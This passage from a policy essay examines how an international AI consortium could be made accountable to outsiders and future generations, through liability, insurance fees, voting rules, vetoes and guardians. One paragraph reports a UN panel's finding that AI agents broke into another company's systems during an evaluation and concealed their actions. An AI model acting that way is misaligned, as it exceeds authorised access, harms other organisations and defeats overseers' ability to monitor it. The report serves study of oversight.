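Even if outsiders won damages, the cost might not change the members' decision. A bill the size of Fukushima's, divided among the 766 million people in the nine founding states, would come to about $114 each. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that damages don't deter governments the way they deter firms, because politicians respond to votes and the money comes from taxpayers. A government would probably lose fewer votes over a payment of $114 per person than over a failure to deliver new medicines.

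### Paying before the disaster

The largest disasters would exceed anyone's ability to pay. Suppose a consortium had $10 trillion and owed $10 million for each death abroad. It could compensate a million deaths in full. If ten million people died, it could pay only a tenth of what it owed. If humanity went extinct, it would owe $80 quadrillion, over 600 times the world's yearly output, and no courts or claimants would remain.

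Existing AI law doesn't address this. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products makes manufacturers of software, including AI, strictly liable for death, injury and some other harm, with no overall cap. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. It will help someone injured by a faulty medical chatbot, but it compensates people after the harm is done.

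In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He would hold them strictly liable for accidents, require them to carry insurance, and add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much worse one could have happened.

Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, more than anyone could pay, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. The expected damage from the disaster is $10 billion. If a court would impose $100 billion in punitive damages for the accident, the developer would also expect to pay $10 billion, the same as if it had to pay for the disaster itself. It would then have a reason to fix the flaw before anyone was hurt.

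This works only if a small accident comes first and the developer survives the penalty. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreversible harm, there would be no earlier accident to penalize. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which are among the most useful sources of information about safety.

Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and even experts disagree widely about that. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the small accident had done $50 million of damage, the award here would be 2,000 times that. Legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the limit on the size of awards, which comes from the constitution.

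Penalties for the risk of extinction would be harder to pay. With the same 10% chance of a warning, a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing eight billion lives valued at $10 million each would require a penalty of $800 trillion. If the risk were 1 in a million, the penalty would be $800 billion, which a rich consortium could pay. Weil's method could therefore make a developer pay for the full risk of extinction only when that risk was already very small, although a penalty as large as the developer could afford would still make it more careful.

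Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws more directly on nuclear law. It proposes that developers of the most advanced models have strict and exclusive but limited liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. They would also have to buy insurance. Trout argues mainly that insurers would monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. This could improve safety even if the cap on liability was low.

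Nuclear insurers, however, can inspect familiar machines with decades of operating records. An American site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. The insurer can set that price because serious accidents are rare and it knows the most it could lose. An insurer would have no comparable record for a first launch of superintelligence. A consortium could also refuse to share its secrets, and the insurer couldn't compare it with a safer competitor.

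Trout's second proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), deals with damage above any private limit. The government would insure developers against it and charge a fee that rose with the risk. To set the fee, it would survey experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum. The method asks each expert to answer and to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory this makes honesty the best strategy, but the method can't correct a mistake that nearly all the experts share.

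Like Tan's collateral, a fee has a great advantage over a lawsuit because it is due while everyone is still alive. If the members in the example faced a 5% risk and paid 5% of outsiders' possible losses in advance, the fee would be 45.5, more than four times their gain from a successful launch, so they would wait.

But Trout designed the system for private companies and a separate government. In a consortium, the governments would own the developer, so they would charge themselves and keep the money. The fee would change their decision only if it went to someone else, such as a fund for countries outside the consortium, and if people independent of the members estimated the risk. Members would have to agree to both conditions in advance, when they might still be unsure how much the launch would be worth to them.

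### Claims by people not yet born

People born after an accident can sometimes claim compensation for it. Britain's Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976 lets a child claim from a nuclear operator if the child was born disabled because radiation harmed a parent. Courts have been unwilling to go much further. In 1991 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a girl whose grandmother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage that damaged the reproductive organs of many daughters of women who took it. The judges worried that liability would otherwise have no natural limit.

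The 30-year limit for nuclear injuries also excludes nearly everyone in later generations. Legislators could extend it, but a long delay makes it harder to prove what caused an injury and less likely that the developer still exists. A major launch would also change who met whom and which children they had. A person born in 2150 might exist only because of the launch that left the world poorer, so they would struggle to show that they would have been better off without it.

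Extinction would leave no later generation to make a claim. Damages for a death normally go to relatives or the dead person's estate, and courts award nothing for descendants who will never exist. Even perfectly enforced liability would therefore make a consortium account for harm to every living outsider, but not for the future lives that extinction would prevent.

A government can still collect money for future people without waiting for them to sue. From 1983, American nuclear companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a fund for the permanent disposal of their waste, much of which will be dangerous for thousands of years. The payments stopped in 2014, after a court found that the government could no longer justify the fee because it had abandoned its plan to bury the waste at Yucca Mountain. The fund has more than $40 billion, but the United States has no permanent disposal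 site for the waste.

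## Could outsiders and future people be given a say over scaling?

Liability would make the consortium pay for harm to outsiders, while a vote would let them refuse the risk in advance. The most important decision may be whether to *scale*, or train a larger and more capable model. The consortium makes that decision well before a launch, and a system can become dangerous during training.

### Two-thirds of which votes?

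Under Forethought's draft treaty for MacAskill's consortium, countries vote in proportion to their equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own with 52%. Major decisions, which need two-thirds, include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and which countries are in good standing, but not whether to train a larger model. The other members could restrict training through the responsible scaling policy, which also needs two-thirds of the votes. If that policy didn't clearly cover the next training run, the United States could order the run alone.

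The two-thirds rule may offer less protection than it seems to, because the proposal doesn't settle whose shares count. Companies' shares carry no votes. The 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing may or may not carry votes. Seats on the board of governors go only to countries that have provided more than 1% of the investment. The table shows how much it matters whose shares count.

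| Shares that count as votes | US share of the vote | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The nine founders' | 78% | None |
| The founders' and those of countries in good standing | 68% | None |
| The founders' and the 23% for sale, if countries buy all of it | 58% | 9% |
| All shares | 52% | 15% |

Until other countries had bought a substantial stake, the United States might be able to approve the scaling policy or amend the treaty without any partner's support. The main text of MacAskill's proposal prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement. Outsiders couldn't block anything under either version. Even if all the other shares carried votes and all those votes were cast against a launch, the nine founders' 67% would be just enough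 to approve it.

Intelsat had a clearer rule. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European votes. But for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the votes of those three countries were then enough. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

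Under Intelsat's interim agreements, countries that joined later could never hold more than 17% of the votes in total. The permanent agreements of 1973 were fairer, limiting the United States to 40% of the votes and adding an assembly in which each country had one vote, but by then the satellites already covered the world. The AGI treaty would follow a similar timetable, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner, so outsiders might get better terms only after the most dangerous decisions had been made.

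### Warning the neighbours

Outsiders could have anything from a right to information to a veto. Each option has a precedent.

| What outsiders could do | Precedent | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Read independent findings | UN scientific panel on AI | A public assessment of one serious incident |
| Comment before a decision | Espoo Convention | Changes to some projects, but no power to stop them |
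| Attend and speak | Observers at the International Seabed Authority | Possibly some growth in support for a moratorium |
| Vote | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Real influence within narrow powers |
| Block a decision | Chambers of the Seabed Authority's Council | No authorised mining, but an American attempt to bypass the Authority |

The Espoo Convention, in force since 1997, covers projects such as power stations and pipelines, mostly in Europe. A government planning such a project must warn any country the project might seriously harm, share its environmental study, let people there comment, and consult their government. It must take the comments into account, but it still makes the decision. Lithuania complained about a nuclear plant that Belarus was building about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken the rules,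 partly because it had not properly justified the site, but Belarus started the plant the next year.

Consultation works better when the developer can accommodate an objection without giving up much. The company behind the first Nord Stream gas pipeline consulted all nine countries around the Baltic and adjusted parts of the route. An AI consortium could add a test that Kenya asked for, but if Kenya objected to a trillion-dollar training run, the consortium would probably go ahead anyway.

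The International Court of Justice has also treated consultation as a duty, but not one that gives the neighbour a veto. In 2010 it ruled that Uruguay had broken a treaty by approving paper mills on a shared river without properly informing Argentina. But it let the completed mill keep operating, because Argentina had not proved that the pollution was harmful enough. The court added that general international law requires an impact assessment when an industrial project may seriously harm a shared resource.

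The court went further in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change that Vanuatu had campaigned for. It unanimously found that states have a legal duty to take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and to cooperate to prevent it. A state that breaches the duty may have to end the breach and pay compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but outsiders could seek a similar one on AI through a vote in the UN General Assembly, without the consortium's permission. They would need to start early, since the climate opinion took 28 months from the Assembly's request. They would also have to persuade the judges that duties developed for rivers and the atmosphere apply to AI.

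### What the UN's AI bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their mandate, set out in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), excludes military AI. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and publish a yearly report. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could probably estimate the danger of a larger model but couldn't tell a consortium not to train it. The mandate also doesn't give the panel any right to inspect a developer's systems.

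The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already shown that it can be useful. Its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation that summer. The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It didn't need the UN's approval to publish this, which gave it more independence than CERN's reviewers had.

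But the brief came out after the break-in was over. The panel had warned in July that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Outsiders would need the panel's assessment before a launch that might be irreversible. A consortium could agree by treaty to give the panel its safety case six months before crossing a danger threshold, and to let the panel publish its opinion with the technical secrets removed.

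The Dialogue is a discussion that lasts at most two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must try to reach "common understandings" on priorities, although governments still disagree about what institutions they want (Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026)). Neither body can delay a training run, and the General Assembly may decide the future of both at a review planned for September 2027.

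### Seats, votes and a veto

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters and must do so for the benefit of all humankind. Its members are 171 states and the European Union. Environmental groups can attend as observers and speak, but can't vote. More than 40 governments now support a moratorium on mining, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Center is one of the groups campaigning for the moratorium. It's hard to tell how much the observers contributed to this support.

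Voting seats give outsiders more power, but the value of those seats depends on what the body can decide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 governments with one vote each. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22. In 2006 Brazil, Egypt and India were among the 27 that voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and three voted against. But the board can't order a country to close a reactor or give up nuclear weapons.

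The nuclear powers accept the IAEA's board partly because the agency mostly inspects other countries. A similar board for an AI consortium would have outsiders supervising the most powerful members, who would have much less reason to agree to it.

The Seabed Authority comes closest to giving outsiders a veto. Its 36-member Council has four chambers: large consumers of the metals found on the seabed, large exporters of those metals, large investors in seabed mining, and the remaining developing countries. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one chamber can block them. Some key decisions need consensus, as UNCLOS Debate explains. The Authority has issued exploration contracts but has never authorised commercial mining, and governments will still be negotiating the rules in 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep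 Ocean?* (2026).

Once its technical commission has recommended a mining plan, however, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. If the Council fails to decide in time, the plan counts as approved, according to the treaty text at the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library. Two governments in a four-member chamber could therefore save a plan that the other 34 opposed. If a consortium copied this rule, deadlock would lead to a launch. Outsiders would be much safer if they held fewer seats but nothing could happen without a vote to approve it.

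A veto also gives little protection if the strongest party can leave. The United States never joined the Authority, and in 2025 it began a process to license seabed mining under its own 1980 law. The mining company TMC applied for American permits for many of the areas it was exploring under contracts with the Authority. When the Authority opened an inquiry, two of TMC's subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal (Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026)). With half of the consortium's data centres on its territory, the United States would be in a strong position to do something similar.

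Encryption might make leaving harder. MacAskill suggests encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The consortium could give some of the parts to Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya. This would work best for preventing anyone from moving or releasing a finished model, because the weights have to be usable inside the data centre during training. To stop training, outsiders would need some control over the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals for countries to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that they could halt development by withholding them. Governments have not built such a system, and Finke assumes in his analysis that they won't have one.

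### Who should have a say?

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this principle would give nearly everyone in the world a say in many decisions. Who is affected depends on which options are considered and which one is chosen, so the only way to be sure of including them all is to include everyone who might be affected. Goodin recognised that this was impractical and considered alternatives, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

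The principle seems too demanding for most policies, because almost anything a large country does affects someone abroad. It is easier to apply to a danger threshold, because a launch that might kill everyone affects everyone. Very few decisions do, so a vote on the launch wouldn't lead to foreigners voting on ordinary policies such as Canada's school budget.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane are more sceptical about global voting. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), they argue that no world public is organised enough to control powerful institutions the way voters control a government. They look instead to other pressures, including courts, funders, markets, professional peers and reputational damage. They also distinguish accountability, which means judging and punishing actions after the fact, from checks that prevent a decision in advance. This distinction supports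 a veto for extinction-level risks, since nobody would be left to judge or punish. For smaller harms, where survivors could sue or stop cooperating, accountability may be enough.

### Secrets, delays and bought votes

Members would object that outsiders might leak secrets. This is a good reason to withhold the weights and training methods, but not the estimated chance of catastrophe. A small group of inspectors could examine the system and report whether it met an agreed limit, without explaining how to build it.

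The objection about speed is stronger during a race or an attack, when a few weeks might matter. A consortium with no serious rival would have more time, although old or ill people would still lose from a delay. The members could limit the veto to a few decisions, such as crossing a danger threshold, and exempt everyday research. They could also copy Intelsat and relax the requirement after a fixed period, but that period would have to be long enough for safety research to lower the risk substantially. If the research cut the risk by 10% a year, a one-year delay would lower a 5% risk only to 4.5%, while a five-year delay would lower it to about 3%.

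Deadlock is a bigger danger in a body that includes everyone. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but makes agreement harder. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax a limit on AI training, but expects governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to sign. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing. Outsiders could sit in that organisation and influence the conditions before any particular model was ready. However, his plan would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so a determined member could escape whatever the organisation decided.

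Votes can also be bought. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that a country's American aid rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and by more in years when the Council's votes mattered most. A rich consortium could offer far more than ordinary aid. Secret ballots and seats chosen by lot would make buying votes harder, though secret ballots would also keep citizens from knowing how their own government had voted.

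### Would outsiders vote for caution?

Giving outsiders a say would slow scaling only if they wanted to slow it. So far, their public statements mostly concern access. In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a joint statement with China. It asked for finance, technology and training. It endorsed safety and human oversight in general terms but did not ask anyone to slow down. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for a share of the benefits and objected to a few large economies deciding alone. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security.

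Governments' priorities may differ from those of their citizens. In written submissions before the meeting, governments gave the highest priority to building their own capacity, while most other groups, including academics, companies and civil society, put safety first (Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*). This is only weak evidence, because the people who made submissions were not a random sample of any country's citizens.

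Outsiders have also pushed for speed elsewhere. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors one of TMC's subsidiaries, invoked a treaty clause that gave the Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. Nauru has about 12,000 people and few other sources of income. In 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board held up plans for an international reserve of reactor fuel because they feared it would become an excuse to stop them from making their own fuel.

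Governments that want cheaper medical AI this year could still vote against a launch with a known chance, say 5%, of killing everyone. Kenya and South Africa, both members of the Group of 77, signed the September appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### A vote or a share of the profits?

In the running example, members would gain 10 from a launch or lose 90 in a catastrophe, while outsiders would gain 10 or lose 910. Outsiders would accept a risk of at most 1.1%, so giving them a veto would lower the consortium's limit from 10% to 1.1%. The world as a whole would accept 2%, so the veto alone would be slightly too strict.

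Bargaining could correct this. At a risk of 1.5%, members expect to gain 8.5 and outsiders expect to lose 3.8. If members paid outsiders 5 in advance, both would come out ahead and outsiders could withdraw their veto. At a risk of 5%, members expect to gain only 5 and outsiders expect to lose 36, so members couldn't afford to buy their consent. If representatives were honest and payments were fair, the limit on risk would settle at about 2%.

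The payment has to reach the people who bear the risk. Suppose an outside government received its country's payment of 10 but gave its citizens' losses only a tenth of their proper weight, and so counted them as 91. It would agree to a launch at a risk of up to 10%, the same limit as the members, so its veto would not protect its citizens.

Sharing the gains could also make members more careful, even if outsiders had no vote. If members gave away half of their 10, their limit would fall to about 5%. If they divided the combined gain of 20 equally among all the world's people, they would keep only 1.8, and their limit would be the world's 2%. But members would have to give up 82% of their expected gain. Since they could change their minds once they had the technology, a vote would help outsiders enforce the promise to share.

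Profit shares have the opposite effect on the people who receive them. In the earlier case, outsiders who stood to gain 250 would accept a risk of up to 22%, so if they had votes, they might push a reluctant consortium to launch at a 15% risk. That could be a reasonable choice for people alive today, because the gains are real, but their descendants would have no say in it.

The form of the payment also matters because a dividend that depends on a successful launch gives outsiders a reason to hurry, unlike benefits they receive during the wait, such as free use of existing medical systems. If half of the outsiders' 10 came from systems that already existed, a launch would add only 5, and the highest risk they would accept would fall from 1.1% to about 0.5%. A consortium that wanted outsiders to restrain it should therefore share safe technology early instead of promising them a large dividend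 later.

### Someone to speak for the unborn

Future people can't vote, bargain or accept payment, so somebody alive has to represent them. Several countries have tried this, giving the representatives different powers, with mixed results.

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from the government and give opinions on bills. Parliament had to give him time to prepare those opinions, so in practice he could threaten to delay a bill. Some members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. Parliament appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and abolished the post in 2010.

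Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases about the environment. He opposed a military radar on a protected hill above the city of Pécs, and the government eventually built it elsewhere. Residents and the city had also fought the radar, so the move can't be credited to him alone. In 2012 Hungary merged his office into that of its general human rights commissioner, where his successors became deputies with less independence.

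Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what these bodies do and make recommendations, but can't overrule them. They must publish a response to the recommendations. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it, although a public inquiry had recommended building it. He cited the cost and the damage to wetlands. Howe may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave would have been enough to cancel the road without her campaign.

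The two offices that could interfere most directly lasted five years and less than four, while the weaker Welsh office has lasted ten. With only three cases, this could easily be a coincidence. But it suggests that if a consortium had a guardian for future generations strong enough to stop a launch, the members would have a reason to abolish the post just before they wanted to launch. The treaty could require every founder's consent to remove the guardian.

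In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate act put off too much of the cutting of emissions until after 2030, which threatened young people's freedom later in life. In response, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% within months. The successful claimants were already alive, however, so the ruling helps young people more clearly than people who don't yet exist.

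International commitments are weaker. In September 2024 the UN adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to take later generations into account. It isn't binding and gives nobody the power to challenge a decision. The think tank CFG has asked the Global Dialogue on AI to commission a paper on "intergenerational reversibility", which seems to mean whether later generations could undo what this one does. That question would suit a launch decision well, because nobody has to guess what people in 2200 will want to answer it.

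Some experimental evidence suggests that a representative can help. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three people in Japan divide money between themselves and later groups. Only 28% of groups chose the option that preserved money for later groups. When one member of each group was assigned to speak for those who came later, 60% did. The amounts were small and no lives were at stake, but the representatives changed many decisions through discussion alone, without a veto.

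A guardian at a consortium would need clear instructions. One who wanted humanity to survive would usually favour waiting, while one who saw AI systems as worthy successors might support a launch that killed everyone. To avoid relying on one person's philosophy, the founders could write a maximum risk of extinction into the treaty and have the guardian check only whether a launch met it. Finke expects a condition that captures the true risk to be hard to verify, so the guardian would still need access to the evidence and enough time to find mistakes in it.
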